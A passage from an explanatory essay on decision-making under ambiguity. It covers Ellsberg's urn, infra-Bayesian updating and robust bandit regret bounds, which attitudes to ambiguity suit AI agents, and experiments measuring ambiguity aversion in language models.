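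New information brings the problem back. Suppose that regret in the urn example depends on the color drawn. Naming black causes regret only when the ball is red, so its expected regret before the agent learns anything is exactly 1/3. The expected regret of naming red could be as high as 2/3, so the agent plans to name black. Once it learns that the ball is not yellow, the highest expected regret is 1 for black and 2/3 for red, so it switches to red. Keeping lost opportunities in the menu can't prevent this switch, because the agent hasn't lost any.

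Halpern and Leung show that an agent must include forgone opportunities to avoid such reversals, but that this isn't sufficient. They give a further condition on the agent's beliefs that is necessary and sufficient, and a simpler sufficient condition that resembles rectangularity. They note that beliefs often aren't rectangular in practice. Replacing worst-case payoffs with regret therefore doesn't avoid the conflict.

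### Are these costs irrational?

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, treat these problems as evidence against the view that Ellsberg's choices are rational. If ambiguity-averse agents stick to their plans, they become sensitive to irrelevant sunk costs. For example, a prize for drawing a yellow ball still influences their choice after they learn that the ball isn't yellow. If they abandon their plans, they may avoid useful information. Al-Najjar and Weinstein also argue that the sets of priors in these theories have little to do with what economists normally mean by beliefs, because there is no useful way to update the sets.

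The paper explains the Ellsberg choices as a misapplied heuristic. In everyday life, the person offering a bet can often manipulate the odds, so it is wise to avoid a bet when only the other side may know the odds. People carry this habit into experiments where nobody can change the urn. As with Raiffa's coin, this reasoning would justify pessimism toward an opponent but not toward an environment that is merely unknown.

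Siniscalchi defended ambiguity-averse preferences in a reply the same year. Consistent planning provides part of an answer, because an agent that turns down information may be doing so to commit itself to its plan. People do this when they keep sweets out of the house, and few would call them irrational. But the comparison is imperfect, because a dieter expects temptation to distort a later choice, while a maxmin agent expects only to receive accurate news and recalculate. If that calculation is the right way to choose, it is hard to see why the agent should give something up to prevent it.

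Nehring agrees that the literature has not shown the Ellsberg choices to be rational responses to ambiguity, but concludes instead that rational choice under ambiguity should aim for robustness, meaning decisions that hold up across the admissible probabilities, rather than avoid ambiguity itself. On this view, the best choice legitimately depends on its context, and an agent can violate the usual consistency conditions without making a mistake. That makes it easier to defend an agent that names black because of what yellow would have paid. Betting on black or yellow wins 2/3 of the time whatever the urn contains, and an agent that switches to red after the news gives up that guarantee.

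## Infra-Bayesian agents and learning under worst-case beliefs

An agent that names black because of what yellow would have paid needs some record of that payoff after yellow has been ruled out. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing in 2020, builds this record into how an agent updates its beliefs. They developed the theory mainly to explain how agents can learn when their environment is too complicated for them to model exactly, rather than to ensure consistency.

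### When no model in the class is true

Most guarantees for Bayesian learners assume realizability, which means that the true environment is among the hypotheses with positive prior probability. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Gelb, 2025) illustrates what can happen when this assumption fails. An agent predicts coin flips on the assumption that they are independent and have a fixed bias. If heads and tails in fact alternate, the agent's estimate settles at 1/2, which is a tolerable approximation. But if the sequence is one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, its forecasts never settle. At the end of each long run, the agent gives a probability of about 2/3 to the outcome it has just been seeing, and the next run, which is twice as long, contains only the other outcome.

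Appel and Kosoy, posting as Diffractor and Vanessa, argue in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* that realizability fails for any agent that acts in the real world. The world contains the agent itself, and perhaps more complex agents, so a hypothesis simple enough for the agent to compute can't describe all of it. Kosoy and Pathak (2026) describe a related problem in games in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*. Each of two players assumes that the other's strategy belongs to a certain class. A strategy that does well against everything in the class may lie outside it, so if both players learn well, both assumptions can be false.

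A reader of Gelb's post objected that a learner can sometimes identify the right hypothesis without being able to compute it in general. For example, finding the largest group of mutually connected points in a network is very hard, and so is finding the largest group with no connections. But a learner that only needs to tell which of the two a machine is computing can give it a fully connected network, where both answers are obvious. Another commenter replied that such cases are contrived, and that any class of hypotheses that people could write down and an agent could learn is unlikely to contain an exact description of the universe. The reply is convincing for agents in open-ended settings, but less so for an agent that runs a single well-understood machine.

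Kosoy and Appel's solution is to let each hypothesis describe only part of the environment. For example, the hypothesis "every second bit is 0" leaves the other bits open. Formally, this hypothesis is the set of all probability distributions under which every second bit is 0, and the agent values a plan at its lowest expected utility over the set. If the hypothesis is true, the plan's expected utility is at least that high, however the rest of the environment behaves.

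Gelb illustrates the advantage with a bet against Omega, an excellent predictor. Omega asks one of two yes-or-no questions, each with a 1/2 chance that the answer is "yes". A correct answer earns the agent $1.10, a wrong one costs it $1, and it may decline to bet. A Bayesian who assumes that Omega's choice of question is unrelated to the agent's answers expects to gain 5 cents per bet. But three quarters of the time, Omega can find a question that the agent will get wrong, so the agent loses 47.5 cents per bet on average. An infra-Bayesian agent can make no assumption about how Omega chooses the question, in which case it declines to bet.

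A Bayesian who had thought of this possibility would decline too, so the example shows the danger of a wrong prior more than a fault in Bayesian reasoning. The infra-Bayesian agent's refusal also depends on whether it can randomize unpredictably. If it answered by flipping a coin whose outcome Omega couldn't foresee, it would be right half the time under every distribution in the set, and the bet would again be worth 5 cents. Diffractor and Vanessa deliberately don't assume such a coin exists, because the environment might be able to read or bias it.

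### Affine measures

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, give a simplified version of the theory for finitely many outcomes. The basic object is an affine measure, which consists of a probability distribution μ over histories, a scale λ and an offset b, where λ and b are at least zero. It gives a payoff function f the value

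λ × E_μ[f] + b.

The agent's belief state, called an infradistribution, is a set of affine measures, each made up of a scaled probability distribution and a constant offset. The lower expectation of a function f is the lowest value that any of these measures gives it, and the agent chooses the policy whose utility has the highest lower expectation. Before any evidence arrives, every scale can be 1 and every offset 0, in which case the agent's rule is ordinary maxmin over a credal set.

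A designer can combine hypotheses by averaging them in a weighted mixture, as a Bayesian would, or by keeping them all as separate candidates for the worst case in an unweighted union. In the example of Keep, Hedge and New, a mixture with weights of 0.35 on M1 and 0.65 on M2 gives New a value of 48, so the agent chooses New. The union of M1 and M2 gives New a value of 20, so the agent chooses Keep. The two operations can also be nested. The union of a mixture with p = 0.1 and one with p = 0.6 gives the same choices as the credal set from 0.1 to 0.6.

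The difference matters for models like M5, in which the site burns down whatever the agent does. M5 makes every act tie in a union, but in a mixture it adds the same amount to every act's value, so it doesn't affect the choice.

### Keeping the value of the other branch

Suppose the agent makes an observation. Let L be 1 for histories that fit the observation and 0 for the rest, and let g be the payoff in each history if the agent follows its plan. The update replaces each affine measure (λμ, b) with

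( λμL, b + λ × E_μ[(1 − L) × g] ).

The first part of the update deletes the histories that the observation rules out, without scaling the remaining probabilities back up to 1. The second part adds to the offset whatever those histories would have contributed to the agent's expected payoff. The agent then rescales the whole set together so that a constant payoff of 0 has the value 0 and a constant payoff of 1 has the value 1, which doesn't change how it ranks its options. If the set contains only one measure, the rule reduces to Bayes' rule.

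In Ellsberg's urn, let x be the share of black balls, which could be anything from 0 to 2/3. The agent wins 1 if the ball is yellow or if it correctly names the ball's color. It then learns that the ball is not yellow.

| Share of black, x | Weight on red | Weight on black | Offset from yellow | Value of naming black | Value of naming red |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
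| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Naming black is worth x + (2/3 − x) = 2/3 for every x. Naming red is worth 1 − x, which can be as low as 1/3. The agent therefore names black, as it had planned. If yellow had paid nothing, every offset would be 0. Black's lowest value would then be 0 and red's would be 1/3, so the agent would name red, as it would have planned.

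Like the rules Hanany and Klibanoff proposed, this update gives up consequentialism, but it keeps every distribution in the set instead of dropping those that would overturn the plan.

The drawback is that the agent must know what it would have received and done in situations that didn't arise. Diffractor and Vanessa give an example in which an agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". There are two possible environments, to which the agent assigns no probabilities. In the first, it earns 1 if it names the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In the second, if the coin lands tails, it earns 0.5 whatever it says, but if the coin lands heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

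If the coin lands heads, each answer earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, so an agent that considers only the future is indifferent. But if the agent would have said "tails" after tails, the offsets are 0.5 for the first environment and 0.25 for the second. Saying "heads" is then worth 1 or 0.25, while saying "tails" is worth 0.5 or 0.75, so the agent says "tails". If it would have said "heads" after tails, the offsets are 0 and 0.25, and by the same calculation it says "heads".

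The agent's updated beliefs therefore depend on its evidence, its goals, and the rest of its policy, so two agents with the same evidence but different goals can end up with different belief states. Storing the offsets is easy because each measure needs only one number. Aryal and colleagues also point out that the update is linear, so a program has to track only the corner points of the set. Calculating the offsets is harder because the agent has to work out its expected payoff in every branch it has left behind.

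### Optimism about which hypothesis is true

An agent that took the worst case over all its hypotheses at once would often refuse to explore. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, avoids this by treating the hypotheses differently from the distributions within them. The setting, which later papers call a robust bandit, is a game in which one hypothesis h* is true and the learner doesn't know which. In each round:

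1. The learner picks an arm.
2. Nature picks any distribution of outcomes that h* allows for that arm. Its choice can depend on everything that has happened so far.
3. The learner sees the outcome and receives a reward that depends on the arm and the outcome.

Let V(h) be the best worst-case reward under hypothesis h, which is the highest value over arms of the lowest expected reward that h allows. Regret over T rounds is

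T × V(h*) − (the learner's expected total reward).

The learner is therefore competing with an agent that knows the true hypothesis but not what nature will do within it.

One of Kosoy's examples is a system that sets traffic lights. Residents drive to the beach or to the cinema, and the total number of trips is constant on average. The split between the two can change from day to day with the weather, the films on offer or the lights themselves. Each hypothesis specifies the average total and leaves the split open. An ordinary bandit model would require a fixed distribution of traffic for each setting of the lights, which is unrealistic here.

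Kosoy's algorithm keeps a set of hypotheses that fit the data so far. It finds the one with the highest V(h), then repeatedly plays the arm with the best worst case under that hypothesis. Once the outcomes are informative enough, it removes the hypotheses that conflict with them and starts again. The learner is optimistic about which hypothesis is true, but pessimistic about outcomes under that hypothesis.

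Suppose Keep always yields 40. New's average reward in each round is between 50 and 100 under hypothesis A, and between 0 and 30 under hypothesis B. A learner that took the worst case over both hypotheses would value New at 0 and never try it. The optimistic learner compares V(A) = 50 with V(B) = 40 and tries New. If B is true, New will average at most 30, so the learner will soon rule out A and go back to Keep.

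The same reasoning works more generally. As long as the true hypothesis h* is still in the set, the learner follows a hypothesis h with V(h) at least as high as V(h*). If the rewards are as good as V(h), the learner has no regret, even if h is false. If they are worse, they are evidence against h that the learner can use to narrow the set. In suitable classes of hypotheses, this can happen only a limited number of times.

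Like other trials, this exploration is safe only if mistakes do no lasting damage. Robust bandits meet this condition because the same arms are available in every round.

### Regret bounds and computing time

Kosoy proved that the algorithm's regret over T rounds grows roughly as √T when the hypotheses are linear equations about the average outcome. Ignoring constants, the average shortfall over a million rounds is about 0.001 per round. If a clear gap separates the hypotheses, regret grows only as the logarithm of T.

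The constants depend on the number of unknown parameters and on the geometry of the hypotheses. The problem gets harder if the outcomes a hypothesis allows barely touch the edge of the range of possible outcomes, because a small error in estimating the hypothesis can then greatly change its worst case. Kosoy also showed that replacing equations with inequalities can greatly increase regret. For one family of inequalities in D dimensions, regret must grow at least as fast as T to the power (D − 3)/(D − 1), or T^0.9 when D is 21. This matters because designers often have partial knowledge in the form of inequalities, such as "this action yields at least 50". A learner with only a few such hypotheses can test them one by one, as in the example of Keep and New, but a large family of them may be impractical.

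*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) extended the theory to many other problems. Its bounds depend on a measure of how much reward the learner could still be missing under hypotheses compatible with its current predictions. A prediction is compatible with a hypothesis if it is close to some distribution that the hypothesis allows. The learner's predictions come from a simulated betting market, with one bettor for each hypothesis and another that profits when the market overestimates rewards.

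For linear robust bandits, this reduced the bound's dependence on the number of parameters from quadratic to linear. For robust Markov decision processes with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, the bound over T episodes is roughly H√(S³AT), whereas the best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3). Each episode starts afresh, so a mistake can't ruin later episodes. The upper and lower bounds don't match, but they determine which problems a learner can solve with regret that grows as T raised to a power below 1. Appel and Kosoy didn't try to make the algorithms fast.

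In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak found a learner for this problem whose regret grows as √T, up to logarithmic factors, and whose running time is polynomial in T and the size of the problem. It applies when the arms and the possible outcomes each form a ball, the reward is linear, and the hypotheses are linear equations. No learner's regret can grow much more slowly, because these problems include ordinary linear bandits, for which √T is the best possible rate.

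The simpler of their two algorithms, with regret of about T^(2/3), shows how the learner works. It maintains a deliberately narrow guess about which average outcomes are possible for each arm. A narrower guess contains fewer bad cases, so it makes each arm's worst case look better, which is where the optimism comes from. The learner plays the arm with the best worst case for a block of rounds. If the average outcome falls outside the guess, it widens the guess to include it. The number of times it has to do this grows only as the logarithm of the block's length. The √T version ends a block as soon as the outcomes are far enough from what the learner expected. (OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found this improvement, working from the researchers' notes.)

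Small changes make the problem NP-hard, such as letting the outcomes form a simplex (as probabilities over a finite list of outcomes do) instead of a ball, letting the arms form a general polytope, or making the equations slightly more complicated. In these cases, finding the arm with the best worst case is hard even when the learner knows the true hypothesis, so the difficulty comes from the maxmin rule rather than a lack of data. Kosoy and Pathak also constructed a problem in which finding the best arm is easy but learning is still hard.

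### A first working agent

Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. It handles problems with a few possible outcomes and no changing state. As a check, they gave it a single affine measure and ran it on four two-armed bandits. It made the same choices and had the same regret as a Bayesian agent with the same prior.

In the next test, the reward probabilities of two arms could change arbitrarily every round, between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second arm, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. It could fall short of the better arm by at most 0.3 per round, compared with 0.5 for an agent that always chose the first arm. However, each Bayesian agent in this test was certain of one extreme combination of probabilities. Aryal and colleagues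 acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second arm.

A third test compared the agents in a bandit that might contain a trap. One arm paid 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In a risky world, the arm that paid more often also had a small chance of paying −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigned probabilities to which arm paid more often, but not to whether the world was risky.

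| Chance that the world is risky | Agent | Agent's prior for a risky world | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian | 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian | 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent matched the well-informed Bayesian and did far better than the badly misinformed one. Thompson sampling, which explores by acting on a randomly drawn hypothesis, barely helped the misinformed Bayesian. In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was about 100 times the Bayesian's, because it chose the worse arm almost every time.

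The comparison with the misinformed agent is also limited evidence. Judging from the regret figures, each pull of the trapped arm had about a 1% chance of catastrophe, which lowers that arm's average reward by about 10. A Bayesian agent that knew which arm gave rewards more often would therefore avoid the trapped arm if it put the probability of a risky world above about 4%. The misinformed agent failed because its prior was both very wrong and below this threshold, and Aryal and colleagues didn't test any prior between 1% and 99%. Their infra-Bayesian agent also takes the worst case over safe and risky worlds together, without the optimism about hypotheses that lets Kosoy's algorithm explore.

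The last test was Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has already guessed the agent's choice. A transparent box holds $1. An opaque box holds $10 if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. If the predictor is right with probability α, taking only the opaque box yields 10α on average and taking both yields 1 + 10(1 − α), so one box is better when α is above 0.55. The agent chose the better policy at every level of predictor accuracy. Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes because the choice can't change what is already in them. With a 90% accurate predictor, this yields $2 on average instead of $9.

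The agent succeeded because it evaluated whole policies and its model of the predictor depended on the policy. Pessimism played no part, since the agent knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start and so had nothing to learn and faced no ambiguity. Evidential decision theory, which treats a choice as evidence about the prediction, also recommends taking one box here.

Diffractor and Vanessa proposed a method that uses the worst case. The agent considers one environment for each possible prediction and imagines receiving an infinite reward if the prediction is wrong. The worst case is then always an environment in which the prediction is right. With a perfect predictor, taking one box is worth $10 and taking both is worth $1, so the agent takes one. The method works for many problems with predictors, but this version requires policies that don't randomize.

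### A low bar for regret

Kosoy accepts that robust bandits use a weaker notion of regret than other bandits. Suppose Keep yields 50 and the true hypothesis allows New to yield anything from 50 to 100. The best worst-case reward is 50, so a learner that always chooses Keep has no regret, even if New yields 90 in every round and the learner misses out on 40 each time.

Appel and Kosoy give two reasons for accepting this standard. First, in some robust Markov decision processes, regret against the best action in hindsight must grow exponentially with episode length, so no useful guarantee is possible under that stricter standard. Second, several hypotheses can be true at once, and a learner with low regret under all of them does about as well as the most favorable one guarantees. If the class also contains the hypothesis that New yields exactly 90, that hypothesis is true too, and always choosing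 Keep then has a regret of 40 per round.

The strength of the guarantee therefore depends on which hypotheses the designer includes. The theory still needs at least one of them to be true, a weaker form of the realizability assumption it was meant to avoid. A hypothesis that allows everything is certain to be true, but it guarantees nothing beyond the lowest possible reward. More specific hypotheses guarantee more, but are more likely to be false and can make learning slower or computationally intractable. In the traffic example, someone has to know that the total number of trips stays constant while the split doesn't, and the theory gives no general method for finding such regularities.

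## Which attitudes to ambiguity can be defended for AI agents

The designer of an infra-Bayesian agent has to supply its hypotheses, and the designer of any agent has to decide how it should act when its models disagree. While a person's attitude to ambiguity is usually just part of their character, an agent's is a design choice that affects users and bystanders and may go into thousands of copies. It therefore needs a defense that those users and bystanders could accept.

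Many arguments for ambiguity aversion actually support risk aversion, a different utility function or a better prior. One way to test such an argument is to replace the unknown probability with a known one equal to its average. In Ellsberg's urn, the bet on black, whose chance of winning could be anything from 0 to 2/3, becomes a bet with a known 1/3 chance. If the reason for caution is just as good after the swap, it supports one of those alternatives. An argument for ambiguity aversion has to explain why the agent should treat the two bets differently.

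### When no prior is justified

A 2009 argument by Itzhak Gilboa, Andrew Postlewaite and David Schmeidler passes this test. They held that rational beliefs need justification as well as internal consistency. Without relevant information, any choice of prior is arbitrary, and admitting this is more rational than pretending otherwise. A count of the balls can justify a known chance of 1/3, but nothing comparable justifies an average of 1/3 over all possible urns.

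According to Binmore and colleagues, Savage himself called it "preposterous" to apply Bayesian decision theory outside a "small world", roughly a setting where the decision-maker can foresee everything relevant. Naudé (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making*, concludes that expected utility theory limits AI systems to narrow applications of this kind.

But the argument doesn't show that an agent should be pessimistic. An agent without a justified prior could instead minimize regret, weigh its best case against its worst, or act only when all its priors agree. The argument is a good reason to keep several priors, but it doesn't establish which of them should count most. It is also weaker when an agent has records of thousands of similar cases, which give it at least a rough basis for a prior.

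### Permanent and shared losses

When harm may be irreversible, an agent needs an accurate utility function more than it needs ambiguity aversion. In the earlier case, an agent chooses ten times, M1 has a probability of 35%, and under a third model, M3, any departure from Keep does permanent damage worth −10,000. If q is the probability of M3, trying New once and then taking the best act has an expected total of about 597 − 10,380q, compared with 400 for Keep.

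If q is known to be 1%, the trial is worth 493 and a neutral agent accepts it. If q is known to be 3%, the trial is worth 286 and the agent refuses. The size of the damage explains both decisions. An ambiguity-averse agent decides differently only when q is uncertain. If q could be anything from 0 to 2%, a maxmin agent refuses because the trial is worth only 389 at 2%. Refusing avoids an average shortfall of at most 11 but gives up an average gain of as much as 197. The permanence of the damage doesn't justify that trade, because the −10,000 already accounts for it.

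A related problem with software is that copies share their mistakes. Suppose a system recommends one of two treatments to 10,000 patients. The first works for half of all patients. The second works for either 20% or 80% of them, with equal probability. Each patient has a 50% chance of recovery either way, but the first treatment will almost certainly cure between 4,800 and 5,200 people, while the second will cure about 2,000 or about 8,000. A hospital that would regard only 2,000 cures as a disaster has a good reason to choose the first.

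The hospital avoids the treatment it knows less about because it is risk averse about the total across patients. This is not ambiguity aversion, since the example states every probability. An ambiguity-neutral agent will make the same choice if its utility function covers the whole group instead of one patient at a time.

### Adversaries

Ambiguity aversion can protect an agent from people who know more than it does. Suppose an agent buys used parts whose values are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and only the sellers know each part's value. The average is 50, so the agent offers 45 for any part. Only sellers whose parts are worth less than 45 accept, so the agent pays 45 for parts worth 22.5 on average.

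A maxmin agent would offer nothing, since any part might be worthless. But a neutral agent would also offer nothing if it considered which sellers would accept, because the parts it could buy at any price are worth half that price on average. If a neutral agent does make an offer, its mistake is a bad model of the sellers.

The same reasoning can produce Ellsberg's choices. If the person filling the urn wants to avoid paying, they will leave out black balls when the bet is on black, and yellow balls when the bet is on red or yellow. Betting on red, and then on black or yellow, maximizes expected utility against such a person. Binmore and colleagues warn that researchers may mistake such choices for ambiguity aversion. They let subjects see how the experimenters prepared the cards, and they mention a study by Briony Pulford that found significantly more ambiguity aversion after drawing attention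 to possible deceit.

Attackers can probe a copy of an AI agent until they find a situation where it is overconfident, and its designers can't list in advance everything attackers might try. Taking the worst case over whatever an attacker controls is therefore a sensible substitute for a model of the attacker.

### People who bear the consequences

An agent may owe more caution to the people it acts for than to itself. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán 2024), a report written with funding from OpenAI, cites the philosopher Lara Buchak, who argues that when deciding for several people, or for someone whose attitude to risk is unknown, one should adopt the most risk-averse attitude that is still reasonable. Her argument also applies when the probabilities are known, so it supports risk aversion rather than ambiguity aversion in particular.

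A duty to justify decisions does better on the test. Someone harmed by New could ask why the agent put the probability of damage at 1% and not 2%. The designer can answer if 1% is an observed frequency, but if it is the midpoint of a range, the designer can cite only a preference for midpoints.

However, someone who would have benefited from New can ask why the agent used 2%. That complaint is strong if the default was harmful, but weak if the default was acceptable and the lost gain was small. Ambiguity aversion is therefore easiest to defend when the possible harm is far larger than the possible gain, nobody can justify a probability for the harm, and the agent has a safe default. Outside those conditions, the agent seems to meet its duty to justify better by telling people that the models disagree, or by asking them, than by assuming the worst case.

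### What neutrality still needs

Supporters of neutrality can say that a designer who wants caution should put it into the utility function or the prior. The utility function works for permanent and shared losses, but a pessimistic prior is less satisfactory. A designer who wants the agent to choose Keep could set p, the probability of M1, at 0.1, but might need a different prior once the menu changes. The agent would also mislead anyone who asked it how likely M1 was. A maxmin agent can report its whole range of probabilities for M1 and still act cautiously.

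A second argument is that worst-case rules give up value. At p = 0.35, Keep yields 8 less than New on average, but at p = 0.1 it yields 12 more. The size of the loss depends on the prior, which is in dispute. The argument is stronger when it rests on what agents actually earned, as in the bandit tests of NEUBAY, the learner without an explicit penalty. However, those agents could try an arm and go back.

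The remaining objection to credal sets is that their size is arbitrary, but a single prior chosen without evidence is arbitrary too. Nehring goes further and denies that ignorance has a neutral midpoint, because the midpoint would depend on how somebody divides up the possibilities, as in the black marble example. This also counts against scales, such as the one by Gajdos and colleagues, that measure aversion by distance from a central point. Removing an agent's pessimism isn't enough to make it neutral, since the agent still needs a defensible prior.

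### When seeking ambiguity makes sense

If p is 0.15 and the agent chooses once, Keep is worth 40, Hedge 38.75 and New 32, so a neutral agent picks Keep. If it chooses ten times and one trial reveals the true model, Keep is worth 400 in total, while trying Hedge first is worth about 480. The neutral agent now picks Hedge first, which is worse on average in that round, only because it values the information, though an observer might think it liked ambiguity.

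The treatment example changes in the same way. If the hospital can give the second treatment to 100 patients first and then choose for the other 9,900, the expected number of recoveries rises from 5,000 to about 6,485.

Genuine ambiguity seeking means preferring the unknown option even when the agent will learn nothing useful from it. This is hard to defend for its own sake, but it can be a good shortcut. Calculating exactly how much the agent will learn from a trial is often infeasible. Adding a bonus to uncertain options is easy, and online learners that do this have strong guarantees. If mistakes are minor and reversible, a bonus that is somewhat too large does little damage. The bonus should shrink as fewer choices remain, because information has no use after the last one.

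### Robustness instead of aversion

Nehring recommends robustness instead of aversion. A robust choice avoids one-sidedness and gives each reasonable prior due weight. Maxmin does poorly by this standard. With Keep, Hedge and New, it uses only p = 0.1 and gives the rest of the interval no weight.

Nehring offers a rule called simultaneous expected utility as an illustration. It discards acts that the priors unanimously reject, then scores each remaining act f under every extreme prior P:

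( E_P[u(f)] − lowest ) / ( highest − lowest ).

Here "lowest" and "highest" are the lowest and highest expected utilities that the remaining acts have under P. The rule picks the act with the largest minimum score, with a further step to break ties. In the running example, the extreme priors are p = 0.1 and p = 0.6.

| Option | Score at p = 0.1 | Score at p = 0.6 | Smaller score |
|---|---|---|---|
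| Keep | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hedge | 0.79 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| New | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Hedge 70% of the time, New 30% | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

An agent that can't randomize chooses Hedge, and one that can chooses the mixture. Neither result favors certainty as such.

The scores depend on the menu, as regrets do. Nehring defends this by arguing that robustness is a property of choosing an act from a particular menu, not of the act itself. Whether an apple is judged better than a pear should not depend on the basket they are in, but when such judgments don't settle a choice, a person can still ask which option the available viewpoints support most evenly. On this account, ambiguity aversion is only "semi-rational". It is the part of robustness an agent keeps if it insists on ranking acts the same way on every menu.

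The rule makes an agent flip a fair coin between any two acts that the priors can't rank, whatever the stakes, which is alarming for a designer. The agent would flip between Keep and New even if New were worth −10,000 at p = 0.1. Nehring replies that a person who finds the stakes decisive can record a preference, which amounts to narrowing the set of priors. But the hardest judgment then goes back into choosing that set. Nehring also expects the rule to prove too simple. The general aim seems sound, and a designer can pursue it without the coin flip by checking how a policy does under each prior.

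### Whose attitude should the agent have?

Clatterbuck and colleagues use three views that the philosopher Johanna Thoma distinguished in 2023. On the deferential view, an agent should adopt its user's attitude to risk. On the required view, it should follow some external standard, such as maximizing expected value. On the permissive view, it may adopt any reasonable attitude, which could be the developer's own.

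They connect these to two kinds of product. A proxy agent acts in its user's name, for example by sending emails and arranging meetings, and should behave roughly as the user would. An off-the-shelf tool only has to deliver good results, so experts can set its attitude and let users pick from a menu. Investment funds already work this way. In hypothetical figures from the broker Charles Schwab, $10,000 invested in 1970 grew to $389,519 by 2014 in a conservative portfolio and to $892,028 in an aggressive one. The largest loss along the way was 14% for the conservative portfolio and 44.4% for the aggressive one. Schwab's menu has no all-stock or all-bond portfolio.

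The choice between these models depends partly on why a user's attitude matters. Suppose a financial adviser secretly gambles a cautious client's savings and wins. The client has lost nothing if caution was only a way of getting money, but has lost something if they care about not taking such gambles. If attitudes matter in this second way, an agent has reason to defer to its user, within limits. Clatterbuck and colleagues think it would be wrong to match a self-driving car to a reckless driver, and they list intermediate designs, such as deference with guardrails or a default that users can partly adjust. Developers also have a stake, because they share responsibility for what their agents do.

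The report is mainly about risk aversion and mentions ambiguity aversion only as one variety of it. Extending deference to ambiguity raises a separate problem, because ambiguity depends on what the decision-maker knows. A person may avoid foreign shares because they know little about them. An agent with decades of data on those shares could copy the person's choice and avoid them, or copy the person's attitude to ambiguity and buy them. Copying the attitude seems closer to what the person wants, provided the person trusts the agent's data.

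### How averse are people?

Matching the user's attitude to ambiguity also requires that attitude to be stable enough to measure. In the experiments by Binmore and colleagues, each subject had two indifference points, one for red against black and one for "black or white" against "red or white". The two points are the same for an ambiguity-neutral subject. A subject who took the worst case over every possible deck would bet on red over black no matter how few red cards there were.

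In the model that best fitted two of their three versions, subjects were typically indifferent at about 31% red, close to the 33% expected if they treated the unknown colors as equally likely. They departed from this baseline at random, somewhat more often toward ambiguity aversion. A variant of the model with no ambiguity aversion passed one statistical test but failed a stricter one.

How averse people appeared also depended on the method. In one version, 73% of the observations suggested strong aversion when only the choice between single colors counted, but far fewer did when the researchers required aversion in both comparisons. The first two versions gave different results from each other. They asked logically identical questions, but in different words and to subjects in different countries.

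*Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) tested all the axioms behind subjective expected utility. People's choices fitted the theory equally well whether the probabilities were known or unknown, although unknown probabilities left more room for rival theories and individuals varied considerably. However, *An Anonymized Urn-Based Experimental Dataset on Decision-Making under Risk and Ambiguity* (2026) points to a large body of evidence that people systematically depart from the theory under ambiguity.

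A designer therefore can't assume that a typical user is strongly averse to ambiguity. The designer would have to measure each user's attitude, and the results may change with the wording of the questions. Some experimental subjects seek ambiguity when facing losses, and an agent that faithfully copied such a user would choose options with unknown odds just when it might do harm.

### Ellsberg tests of language models

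Language models acquire an attitude to ambiguity even if nobody chooses one for them. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) had models choose between two bets with the same prize, one with a known 50% chance of winning and one with an unknown chance. They report near-complete ambiguity aversion, which they count among the most notable differences from human behavior. Yet when the odds were known, Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, switched to the gamble almost exactly when it had the higher expected value.

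This shows that the model's preference is consistent but doesn't show how strong it is. A model that treats the unknown chance as 50% is indifferent between the bets, so it loses nothing by always choosing the known one. To measure the strength of its aversion, researchers would have to lower the known chance until the model switched, as Binmore and colleagues did with red cards.

The preference was also easy to change, though not always in the direction seen in people. Sadness makes people less ambiguity averse. Adding a "sadness" signal to Qwen3-4B's internal activations had the same effect, but telling the model to act sad made it slightly more averse.

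Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, put 16 questions from psychology to 12 models from 2023 and 2024 and collected 100 answers to each. Six questions concerned preferences, including Ellsberg's. On five of the six, most of Gemini 1.5 Pro's answers violated expected utility in the way people typically do. The same was true of Claude 3 Opus on four and GPT-4 on three. Larger and newer models answered these questions more like humans, but answered questions about beliefs more rationally. The researchers suspect that training on human feedback is partly responsible. Telling a model to think like a rational investor who uses expected utility helped only modestly. The six questions also cover loss aversion and other effects, so these totals are weak evidence about ambiguity.

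Asking a model to imitate its user may not work well either. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) compared the choices of simulated people with those of real survey respondents. Both models it tested were less accurate in Chinese than in English, even though Chinese was closer to the respondents' everyday language.

### Agents that are unsure what people want

Benavoli and colleagues want a robot to represent its uncertainty about human preferences. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that a person values its plan at 10 and a 40% chance that they value it at −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, while deferring to a person who approves only good plans is worth 6. If the person judges wrongly a fraction e of the time, deferring is worth 6 − 10e, which is still better than acting at once if e is below 40%.

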